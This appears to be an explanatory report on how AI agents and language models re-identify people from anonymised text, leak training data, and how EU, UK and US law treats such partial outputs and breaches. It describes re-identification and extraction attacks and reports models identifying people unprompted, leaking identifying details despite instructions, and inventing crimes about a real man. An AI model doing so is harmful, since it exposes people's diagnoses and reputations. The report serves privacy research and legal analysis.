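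Agents do not always outperform older methods. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released for a contest. They gave each method two of a person's ratings, with the dates and scores slightly altered, and 1,000 anonymous histories to choose from. GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56–60% for an older method designed for the task.

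A model can also identify people when nobody asks it to. In a test where the task was ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 connected the anonymous data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a 2006 release by the internet company AOL, chosen because they were rich in clues. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying the person behind a history links them to every search in it, including any about illness, debt or divorce.

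### When the model supplies the name

In most linkage attacks, the name comes from an outside source, but it can also come from a model's training. Wen and Li found that three open models identified 15–28% of the interviewees with web search switched off. The interview supplied the description, and the model matched it to what it had learned about the person in training. Removing a web page or blocking the model's web search would therefore not always prevent an identification.

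Removing names from the text did not reliably prevent identification either. Wen and Li used a standard tool to mask names and similar details in 143 interviews where at least one setup had already identified the person. At least one setup still identified the person in 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. A single wrong attribute therefore offers less protection against an agent that can weigh a dozen other clues than against exact matching.

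Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, rewrote whole passages and tested whether web-search agents could still identify people from the results. The agents identified fewer people than with the other rewriting methods tested, except those with a formal privacy guarantee. But the details that identify a person are often the ones that make a text useful, so a hospital could not remove them all from its letters and still train a good medical model.

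Agents also misidentify people. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. If the text were a hospital letter, the agent could attribute the patient's diagnosis to that person.

As with membership tests, a positive result is less reliable when few of the targets have a match. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 50% of the targets who have a match, names the wrong person for another 5%, and names somebody for 1% of the targets who have no match. By a formula from Lermen and colleagues, 91% of the names are correct if every target has a match, but only 32% if one target in 100 does.

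Identification also becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), gives the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts that it would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. A demonstration on a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on the population of a city.

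### What falling cost changes

Many fragments used to be safe only because identifying someone from them cost more than it was worth. Suppose an investigator charges $50 an hour and needs four hours per person. Identifying the patients in 10,000 anonymous letters would cost $2 million. It might be worth paying $200 to identify a politician, but not each of the other 9,999 patients. At $1–4 per letter, an AI agent could try all of them for $10,000–40,000. An insurer or a blackmailer would no longer need to choose a target first, and could keep only the high-confidence matches.

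Falling cost matters most for details that are easy to look up but tedious to combine, such as a job, a past employer and the year of a house move. It makes little difference when a fragment fits thousands of people and comes with no other clues, because an agent has no way to tell those people apart.

A fragment that is harmless when a model reveals it may later help identify someone. Using web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% from the same interviews at its highest reasoning setting. Nobody can withdraw text that a stranger has already copied. An output's legal status also depends on which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use, so cheaper methods could change that status.

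### Findings from the same model

A tester who assesses each output separately can miss that an attacker could identify someone by combining them. Suppose four testers examine a model trained on the hospital's letters, and each extracts one fact about patient KD-5520-7314. The hospital serves 300,000 people, and one in 20 of them drives for work.

| Finding about the patient | People who fit this finding | People who fit all findings so far |
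|---|---|---|
| A woman born in 1968 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Lives in a village of 800 people | 800 | 5 |
| Drives for work | 15,000 | 0.25 |
| Has epilepsy | Not needed to identify her | Not needed to identify her |

Each of the first three findings fits hundreds or thousands of people, and the fourth appears to concern an anonymous patient. But if a neighbour finds a woman who matches all of the first three, there is an 88% chance that she is the right person. The neighbour would then know that Ruth Calder has epilepsy, although no output contains her name.

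The calculation works only because all four findings concern the same patient. Without the patient number, the woman born in 1968, the villager and the driver could be three different people, and it would be wrong to multiply their shares. The number means nothing to most strangers, but it can connect otherwise useless fragments. Overlapping text can also connect fragments from the same letter, if the model prints it. Testers therefore need to record which person or document each finding came from, as well as what it revealed.

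Checking outputs for names would miss people who can be identified from other details. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the models often left out the name, but 58% of those answers still included distinguishing details, such as the person's job and institution. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship, all of which anyone could have put into a search engine.

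### When everyone in the group has the condition

An attacker can sometimes learn a person's diagnosis without working out which record is theirs, as with the three anonymous letters that all mentioned epilepsy. Sweeney gives an example table of patients in which two Black women born in 1965 share a postcode and both have hypertension, so an attacker who narrows a woman down to those two records learns her diagnosis.

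When k people share the same identifying details, researchers call each of them k-anonymous. An attacker then has only a 1 in k chance of picking the right person's record, but can still learn what all k records have in common, even if k is large.

Suppose a model reveals that the hospital's neurologist saw 40 drivers from one bus company last year, and that all 40 had had a seizure. A manager who knows that a particular driver was among them can be certain that the driver had a seizure, despite having only a 2.5% chance of guessing which of the 40 letters is about that driver. If 30 of the 40 had had a seizure, the manager would have a 75% chance of being right in assuming that the driver was one of them.

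A tester who compares the model with a copy trained without one driver's letter might find no leak, because the copy would learn the same thing from the other 39 letters. To detect this kind of exposure, the tester would have to leave out all 40.

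## When does the law treat a partial output as personal data?

A manager who knows which 40 bus drivers saw the neurologist can learn every driver's diagnosis from a model's output without matching anyone to a letter. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that output can be personal data even though it names nobody and the model would have produced it without any one driver's letter in its training data. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". This definition does not mention secrecy, harm or exact wording, and it does not require comparing the output with what the model would have produced without a person's data.

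An output can be personal data and still be lawful. The neurologist's letter is personal data, and the neurologist may lawfully send it to the family doctor. But whoever decides why and how to use personal data, called the controller, needs a legal ground for using it. The controller must also take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, and must respond when the person it is about asks to see or delete it. These duties apply only to personal data.

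### "Any information"

These words exclude almost nothing. In the *Nowak* case (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the phrase covers opinions as well as facts. The law also sets no minimum amount of information, so the single bit that reveals Ruth Calder's epilepsy is personal data, just as the 36 bits in her patient number are.

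The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even when only software can find the connection. The board adds that the personal data people get from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically.

### "Relating to"

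*Nowak* also explains that information relates to a person when it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The hospital's closing paragraph has no such link to any patient, and neither does the finding that half of the people who take a certain drug have epilepsy. But if Calder's employer tells a chatbot that she takes the drug and asks whether she has epilepsy, the answer relates to her by its content, even if the model was not trained on her letter.

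The GDPR's definition of personal data is much broader than NIST's definition of a confidentiality breach, which counts only what an outsider learns from a person's own data. For example, Acquisti and Gross predicted Social Security numbers from dead people's records. The GDPR does not cover those records, since it protects only the living, but a predicted number for a living person would still be information about that person.

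One output can relate to several people. In *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in September 2025, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had asked former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to its author. A regulator therefore did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to conclude that they related to their authors. By the same reasoning, the neurologist's opinion of Calder's seizures is information about both the neurologist and Calder.

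### Who could identify the person?

A person is identifiable if the controller or another person could identify them using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". This phrase comes from recital 26 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before the articles.

The leading case is *Breyer* (2016). The German government recorded the IP addresses of visitors to its websites, the numbers that identify an internet connection. It could not identify a visitor from a changing address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government because German law appeared to give it ways to get the missing information, for example after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data for the government if the law prohibited identifying the visitor, or if doing so took a disproportionate amount of time, money and work, making the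 risk of identification insignificant in practice.

*EU Court of Justice Issues Landmark Judgment on Concept of “Personal Data”*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on *EDPS v SRB*, describes two ways to read the law, absolute and relative. Under the absolute approach, coded data are personal data for everyone as long as a known third party holds the key. Under the relative approach, whether the data are personal for a given holder depends on how likely that holder is to identify the person. The court chose the relative approach. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Sidley notes that the same interpretation applies under the GDPR.

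Suppose a document contains only the sentence "Patient KD-5520-7314 has epilepsy".

| Who holds the sentence | Could they find out whom it concerns? | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes, from its patient register | Yes |
| An insurer whose claims files list patient numbers | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger with no access to either | Not by any likely means | Probably not |
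| A company whose chatbot prints the sentence for anyone who asks | Perhaps not itself, but some users could | Probably yes |

The last row matters most for language models. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the court held that such a number can be personal data for a repairer or parts dealer who could link it to an owner. The number is then also personal data, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it. A company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot easily rule out use by the hospital's staff, an insurer or a neighbour.

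*EDPS v SRB* also shows that the relevant point of view depends on the duty in question. The SRB had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, and the court judged that duty from the SRB's own position when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. A hospital that sends coded letters to an AI developer would therefore have to tell its patients about the transfer, even if the developer could never identify them.

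### When identification becomes cheap

The EDPB's factors for deciding which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used include the cost and time needed to get additional information, the technology available and how it is developing. All of these have changed since *Breyer*, now that AI agents can attempt an identification for a few dollars. Letters that an organisation stripped of names years ago and correctly judged anonymous may now be personal data, even though their text hasn't changed.

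Sidley's reading of the ruling makes this more likely, because coding the data is enough only if the recipient cannot undo it and cannot identify people by cross-checking other information. A three-column table might pass that test, but a free-text letter that mentions a job, a village and an unusual accident probably would not.

The law sets no percentage for an "insignificant" risk. The neighbour who combined four findings about patient KD-5520-7314 had an 88% chance of picking the right woman, which is plainly significant, while the 1 in 300,000 chance of picking her at random from the hospital's patients is plainly insignificant. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, an attacker who knew only a person's sex, birth year and occupation had an 8% chance of picking the right person, which is hard to call insignificant when the fact at stake is a diagnosis.

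### Traits that a reader can deduce

The GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's partner, and a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, even though no declaration mentioned orientation.

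The same reasoning covers many partial leaks. An output stating that Calder takes a particular epilepsy drug is health data even if the word "epilepsy" never appears. A finding that her blood test was in an epilepsy clinic's training data is probably health data too. It is less clear how strong the inference has to be. If the drug is also commonly used for migraine and only half of the people who take it have epilepsy, the output still reveals that she takes medicine, which is itself health data. For traits such as religion or sexual orientation, a weak statistical clue may not be enough, because otherwise almost any fact about a person would be sensitive.

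The prohibition can still apply to data that has been published elsewhere. One exception covers data that a person has clearly made public. The EDPB notes that the court requires the person to have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public. A patient's diagnosis on a relative's public fundraising page would not meet that test.

### False statements about real people

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection regulator on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of any such crime, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. noyb argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and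 that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not excuse the violation.

The invented crime was personal data because it concerned an identified man. The true details made it easier to believe and would also help a reader confirm that the answer was about him and not somebody with the same name.

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics in the United States, Stout (2026) argues that such mixtures resemble inaccuracy or defamation and should not count as leaks of training data. This correctly describes how the answer arose, since no training record contained the murders. But the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so in Europe data protection law still covers the answer, and the distinction affects what the developer has to fix.

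Gemini gave out Fernando's mobile number as a pharmacy's. The number reaches him, and his phone company knows it is his, so he has a good argument that the answer contained his personal data and that the data were wrong. He would not have to show that the model had trained on anything about him. The argument is weaker if the digits arose by chance, because accepting it would make any list of random valid phone numbers personal data too. He could still point to the answer's effect on him, since strangers keep calling.

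### Does the model itself contain personal data?

A model's parameters might also be personal data, even before anyone prompts the model. If so, a developer who publishes the model is distributing personal data, and a patient might demand that the developer remove her data from it. Otherwise, her rights apply only once the model produces an output about her.

Ireland's regulator put this question to the EDPB in September 2024, and the board answered in December. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. For other models, regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both of insignificant likelihood, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used:

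- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, not just on average. The one e-mail address that Luo and colleagues' largest model completed without any hint could therefore be enough to fail the test.

It is not obvious how to turn the attack results into a likelihood. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, extraction would become likely after 17 attempts for one text, which anyone could manage, and after about 230,000 for another. At a tenth of a cent each, 230,000 attempts would cost $230, but the attacker would still have to recognise the right answer among them. The words "intentionally or not" also cover cases where nobody is attacking. If a detail appears in one conversation in ten million and a chatbot has 100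 million conversations a day, about ten people a day will see it.

Taken literally, the second condition rules out almost every general-purpose chatbot. A model that can correctly give a head of government's date of birth provides personal data about someone in its training data. The test is therefore most useful for specialised models, such as one a hospital trains to summarise letters.

### What a developer has to show

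The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that regulators can consider, none of which is decisive. The table combines this list with the weaknesses that researchers have found.

| Evidence | What it can support | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and filtering of training data | Fewer personal details went in | Filters can miss details in free text |
| Training methods such as differential privacy | No single record had much influence | A fact may appear in many records |
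| Controls on outputs | Users are less likely to obtain personal data | They may do nothing against someone who has the model file |
| Attack tests | The model resisted those attacks | A different attack may succeed |
| Documents on design, risks and testing | The regulator can check the other claims | They may describe safeguards that do not work |

The tests could include membership and attribute inference, and attempts to reproduce training text or reconstruct records. The developer should document who tested the model, when and how, and may compare the amount of training data with the number of parameters. A regulator can accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees use than for one that anyone can download. If the developer's evidence is unconvincing, the regulator can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without extracting anyone's data from the model.

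In July 2025, CNIL, the French regulator, advised developers to look first for signs that a model may have memorized personal data, and normally to test it with attacks unless the risk is clearly negligible. CNIL also treats the model separately from the system around it, so a system that uses a non-anonymous model can still fall outside the GDPR if the system's safeguards make it sufficiently unlikely that users could obtain personal data. This distinction matters to a clinic that rents access to a summarising tool and never holds the model file.

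Developers have a strong reason to want their models to count as anonymous. If a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model later. If the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it has to check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to create it.

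### The case that models store nothing about anyone

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024, before the EDPB's opinion, arguing that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into numbers, and in the authority's view neither the tokens nor the numbers point to a particular person as an IP address does. The authority held to this view despite attacks that recover training text, because it thought they would likely take disproportionate effort. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and a person cannot demand correction or deletion inside it. The authority accepted that outputs can be personal data and that people have rights over them.

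Stout reaches a similar conclusion, mainly about US law. A model's parameters represent probabilities of word sequences and have no entries to look up. Memorization is rare and concentrated in text that appears many times in the training data, and extracting that text usually requires a prompt designed to produce it. Stout argues that the law should deal with outputs and their use, because rules that treat models as databases would discourage useful technology without preventing much harm.

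If the law treated every model file as a copy of everyone's data, each download would be a transfer of personal data, and a single deletion request could require a developer to retrain the model. Most people's details are probably not recoverable from most models, so such a rule would put a heavy burden on developers to protect those people from a very small risk.

Some of Stout's evidence is weaker than it looks. Stout reports that Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 memorized passages in more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, or about 0.1%. But they inspected only 1,800 of those outputs, selected as likely to contain memorized text, so the true number could be much higher. Stout also describes phone numbers as highly predictable text, but only their format is predictable.

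In the planted-number experiments, a small model ranked one nine-digit number first out of a billion because it had trained on it, so its parameters must have contained that information. Nobody could read the number there, but that matters little, as with an encrypted file. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model stores nothing about anyone, but it does not show that a model stores something recoverable about every person in its training data. The case-by-case approach fits the evidence better than either general answer, although developers will find it difficult to prove that they have met its standard.

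Despite their dispute, the EDPB and the Hamburg authority agree that an output about an identifiable person can be personal data. They disagree about what Ruth Calder can demand after such an output. On Hamburg's view, she could ask the operator to stop the chatbot from revealing her diagnosis, but not ask the developer to remove it from the model.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Its status would have depended on which organisation held it. The law would not have applied to an organisation that could not itself identify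 the person, even if a later recipient could.

This would have changed the chatbot row in the table above from "probably yes" to "probably not". A company could have argued that its own staff had no means of identifying patient KD-5520-7314, even though the chatbot was printing her diagnosis for people who could identify her.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected to the change in February 2026. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they argued that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stop being personal, because that would affect what the law covers. According to IAPP, they also complained that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it is not.

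Member states began removing the change the same month, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, protested that this would undermine one of the package's main simplifications. In written comments to the Council of the EU (2026) in March, Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing an updated one.

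Part of the Commission's idea survived for a time in a draft recital (explanatory text) in the same document, which describes information as personal data only for third parties who have the means to identify the person. The Council of the EU later proposed a new article on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, but still left the definition unchanged. In June, Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised this approach for moving substance from the law into recitals and for giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform.

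The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the EDPB would provide technical and legal guidance so that organisations apply the rules in the same way. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The European Parliament must settle its own position before negotiations can start, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its political camps still disagreed widely in October, according to the running news collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, which listed no vote by mid-November. The current definition therefore still applies, and the final law could differ from the Council's text.

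The Council's text keeps the definition of personal data but not every protection that depends on it. noyb's *AI*, published two days after the agreement, objects to another article that would generally presume a legal ground for using personal data "in the context of AI". noyb considers the article's safeguards empty because they repeat existing duties. Calder's diagnosis would remain personal data, but a developer could find it easier to justify training on it.

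### Britain's motivated intruder

UK law uses essentially the same definition as the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, recommends that organisations decide whether someone is identifiable by imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify somebody in the data but starts without inside knowledge. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people who could know the answer. Organisations do not have to assume that the intruder has specialist hacking skills or would commit a burglary.

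The test is easier to apply than a list of legal factors because a tester can act as the intruder and record what they find. Its result now depends heavily on whether a reasonably competent person would use an AI agent.

A reader who knows the person described can pose a greater risk than a stranger. Calder's neighbour, for example, already knows her age, village and job. UK organisations therefore also need to consider people with such knowledge, particularly when a fragment describes a small community.

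### Inferences and AI systems in California

California's privacy law covers information that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. It expressly includes inferences drawn from other personal information to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or abilities. A prediction that Calder has epilepsy could therefore count as personal information even without a record of the condition.

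AB 1008, an amendment to California law in force since January 2025, also states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Stout writes that California law does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. That is literally true, because the amendment refers to systems rather than weights. But the amendment, which Stout does not discuss, weakens the broader claim that California regulates only practices and outputs. The amendment also has no equivalent of the EDPB's "insignificant" likelihood, so its wording might still cover a system that could output someone's details only after thousands of attempts.

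In other respects, California's law is narrower than the GDPR. Stout points out that it excludes certain publicly available information. That exclusion might cover the contact details that Carlini and colleagues' model reproduced, which were already online for a software project. The GDPR, by contrast, covers personal details whether or not they are public. California's law also applies mainly to larger businesses and leaves much medical information to other laws.

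### Initials and last four digits under HIPAA

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). As Stout explains, it binds health-care providers, health plans, organisations that process their data, and contractors who handle patient information for them. If a hospital hires a company to train a model on its letters, both have duties under HIPAA. A developer that trains a chatbot on public web pages usually has none, even if some pages describe people's illnesses.

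HIPAA offers two ways to remove patient data from its scope. In the first, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. The second, called the safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including:

- names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and medical record numbers
- all parts of dates except the year
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of a postcode area with more than 20,000 people
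- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

Under official guidance from 2012, the safe harbor does not cover parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. A tester can apply this rule without estimating how many people match the partial output. Acquisti and Gross's results support the rule, because the last four digits are the hardest part of the number to predict from a birth date and state.

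The safe harbor can be too strict or too lenient. A national dataset of millions fails if it includes one patient's initials, even though they may identify nobody. A record with a birth year, a state, a rare disease and an unusual occupation could pass, yet those details might be enough for an AI agent to find the patient. The actual knowledge requirement helps only if the hospital realises this. Data that fail the safe harbor do not necessarily identify anyone, and the hospital can still ask an expert to assess them.

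### A format, a near miss and a nameless diagnosis

The table shows how these tests apply to five outputs from a model trained on the hospital's letters, assuming that each law covers the organisation concerned. The HIPAA column refers only to the safe harbor.

| Output | EU and UK | California | HIPAA safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient numbers have two letters and eight digits" | Not personal data | Not personal information | Passes |
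| "KD-5520-7814", one digit wrong | Depends on who could link it to a patient | Depends on reasonable linkability | Probably fails |
| "Ruth Calder's number is KD-5520-7814" | Personal data, though wrong | Probably personal information | Fails because of the name |
| "A patient has epilepsy" | Not personal data without more detail | Not personal information without more detail | Passes |
| "A woman born in 1968 who lives in this village and drives for work has epilepsy" | Very probably personal data, and sensitive | Probably personal information | Fails because of the village |

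The format is not personal data, because it describes the hospital's numbering system and relates to no patient. This holds even if the format helps an attacker guess a real number. That number can be personal data, but finding it does not change the status of the format.

The almost correct number has one wrong digit, which leaves 72 possible corrections, and the legal answer depends on who can check them. If a hospital telephone line confirms which number belongs to which name, 72 calls are a means that someone could reasonably be expected to use, and Calder is identifiable. If only the hospital can check, the number may be meaningless to everyone else. Under HIPAA, a medical record number with seven of its eight digits correct contains much more of the original than its last four digits would, so it is hard to see why it should count as de-identified.

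The wrong number may also belong to someone else. If the hospital had assigned 300,000 numbers at random from the 100 million that begin with KD, there would be a 0.3% chance that KD-5520-7814 was in use. If it issues numbers in order, that number probably belongs to whoever registered 500 places after Calder. An output that links that number to epilepsy would then be a false statement about that patient's health, even though the model had memorized nothing about them.

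Whether a diagnosis without a name is personal data depends on what other information is available about the patient. "A patient has epilepsy" could describe thousands of people, but if the chatbot also gave a birth year, a village and a job, a neighbour could be fairly sure who the patient is. Those three facts might come from three different conversations. The legal definition covers people who can be identified indirectly, so if users could tell that the facts all concerned the same patient, a company could not avoid the definition by releasing them one at a time.

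## When does a leak from a model have to be reported as a breach?

Even when an output is personal data, the company behind the model may not have to report it. The GDPR's duties to notify a regulator and tell the people affected apply only to a "personal data breach". A company that deliberately publishes people's details without a legal ground breaks the GDPR, but it may not have had a breach in this narrower sense.

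### The European definition

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" outcomes such as the accidental or unlawful loss or alteration of personal data, or its unauthorised disclosure. A leak from a model has to meet three conditions.

The output must disclose personal data, so the hospital's closing paragraph does not count. This condition probably also excludes guesses. A model's inference that Ruth Calder has epilepsy is personal data, but it does not disclose anything the company held. The same is true of Fernando's phone number if the model produced the digits by chance. So where an output came from matters more for reporting than for deciding whether it is personal data.

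The disclosure must also be unauthorised. A red team works with the owner's permission, so if its testers are the only people who have seen Calder's diagnosis, they have found a weakness but there may be no breach to report. To check whether anyone else has seen it, the owner needs to search its logs for users who received the same answer.

Finally, the leak must involve a breach of security. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treat every personal data breach as a type of security incident, whether or not an attacker is involved. Their examples include a coding error that lets any user see other customers' account details, and an email that sends students' data to the wrong mailing list.

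### Three levels of risk

The company's duties depend on what the breach is likely to do to people.

| Likely effect | What the company must do now |
|---|---|
| A risk to people is unlikely | Keep an internal record |
| Some risk | Keep a record and notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible |
| High risk | Do both, and tell the people affected without undue delay |

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, which the EDPB interprets as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can investigate briefly first. If a user complains that a chatbot printed a stranger's address, the developer can check whether the address is real and where it came from, but a full comparison with a retrained model would take far too long.

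Under the guidelines, the risk depends on the sensitivity of the data, how easily someone could identify the person, and how serious the consequences could be, among other factors. A small detail can raise the risk. A list of customers who receive regular deliveries is fairly harmless unless it shows who has paused them while on holiday, which would be useful to burglars. Revealing a name and address would rarely cause much damage, but revealing an adoptive family's to the child's birth parent could.

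The guidelines also give the example that disclosing data that are already public may pose no likely risk and so need no notification. This would exempt many leaks from models trained on web pages. The case for exemption is weaker when the original page was obscure or its owner has since deleted it, because the model may then give the information to people who would never have found it.

### Is repeating training data a breach of security?

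No European regulator appears to have published a decision or guidance on whether a model that repeats personal data in ordinary use has suffered a breach of security. The nearest cases concern other kinds of failure. In March 2023, a bug in the software that ChatGPT used to store users' data temporarily showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, e-mail addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The leak did not involve data memorized by the model. Italy's regulator later found that OpenAI should have notified it of the incident, and OpenAI challenged that decision in court.

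The Dutch regulator warned in 2024 about breaches that occur when people enter personal data into chatbots. It had received reports of employees doing this without permission, including one at a medical practice who had entered patients' details. If a hospital clerk entered Calder's letter into a chatbot without permission, the hospital might have to report a breach even if no model ever repeated any of it.

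The case for calling a model's leak a breach starts with the word "accidental" in the definition. The hospital did not intend its chatbot to tell strangers about Calder's epilepsy, and the strangers had no right to know. If an employee had sent them the letter by mistake, that would clearly have been a breach, and it would be odd if the hospital did not have to report the same disclosure when a model made it. Regulators also treat attacks on models as a security matter. For example, the UK regulator's guidance on AI discusses membership inference under the duty to keep data secure.

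On the other side, a model that repeats its training text is working as its developer built it, and nobody has bypassed a password or lost a file. If the developer should not have trained on the data, or should have removed it, the GDPR's rules on lawfulness and on limiting the data a company uses already apply. False statements, such as the invented murders in Norway, fall under the duty of accuracy. The GDPR also requires appropriate security at all times, so a regulator could penalise weak safeguards without deciding that a particular output was a breach. A duty to report every such output could also overwhelm regulators with notices about cases such as a chatbot correctly stating where a minor politician lives.

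Drafts of the Digital Omnibus give some support to both sides. A draft that the Council of the EU circulated in May 2026 lists "regurgitation" among the risks that developers should reduce by technical means if they want to rely on legitimate interests as a ground for training. That treats regurgitation as a matter of safeguards. But if a developer finds sensitive data in a model and cannot reasonably erase it, the draft also requires the developer to protect that data from being used to produce outputs. If a law requires that protection and it fails, the failure looks much like a breach of security.

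The argument for a breach is strongest when the data were confidential and the company tried to protect them, for instance with a filter that failed, and weakest when a web-trained model repeats a page its developer chose to include. The hospital would be unwise to treat this uncertainty as a reason not to report. Reporting a leak is not an admission of fault, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an unauthorised disclosure does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate.

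### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies should notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and should have 96 hours to do so, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The EU countries' October 2026 position keeps both changes, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The deadline seems to have been disputed, because the Council of the EU's May draft had gone back to 72 hours.

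| | Current law | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | The data protection regulator | One EU entry point | One entry point in each country |

The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the national entry points would also take reports of cybersecurity incidents. The proposed rules are not yet law.

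Under the change, companies would no longer have to tell regulators about breaches that pose a medium risk. The May draft still required companies to document every breach, but regulators would see the records of less serious ones only if they asked. Many partial leaks would fall into that group. If a model revealed a name and part of an identity number, the company would judge for itself that the risk was not high, and usually no outsider would check. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the privacy regulators themselves, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026.

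Under the May draft, the EDPB would also publish lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk, and review them at least every three years. These lists could clarify how to treat a leaked diagnosis or a partial number, but they would not determine whether a model's output is a breach of security.

### A name plus a listed item

The United States has no general federal law on reporting breaches, but every state has its own. Most follow a pattern that California set in 2002. A company must tell residents when someone without permission acquires computer data that contain

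first name or initial + last name + at least one listed item

The usual items are a Social Security number, a driving licence number, and a bank or card number together with any code needed to use it. Many states have added others, such as medical information or fingerprints. An item generally does not count if the company had encrypted or redacted it.

A tester can apply this rule much faster than the European one, because the tester does not first have to judge who could identify the person. But the rule also misses many leaks. A description that fits only Ruth Calder, such as her birth year, village and job, falls outside the usual rule because it does not contain her name, whatever it reveals about her health.

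State laws raise a similar question about what counts as a "breach of security". California's refers to the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data", and it is unclear whether a person who reads a chatbot's answer has acquired data in that sense. Some states also excuse a company from giving notice if harm is unlikely. Arizona's test is whether the breach is reasonably likely to cause "substantial economic loss". That fits a stolen card number better than a leaked diagnosis, though Calder could point to the loss of her job.

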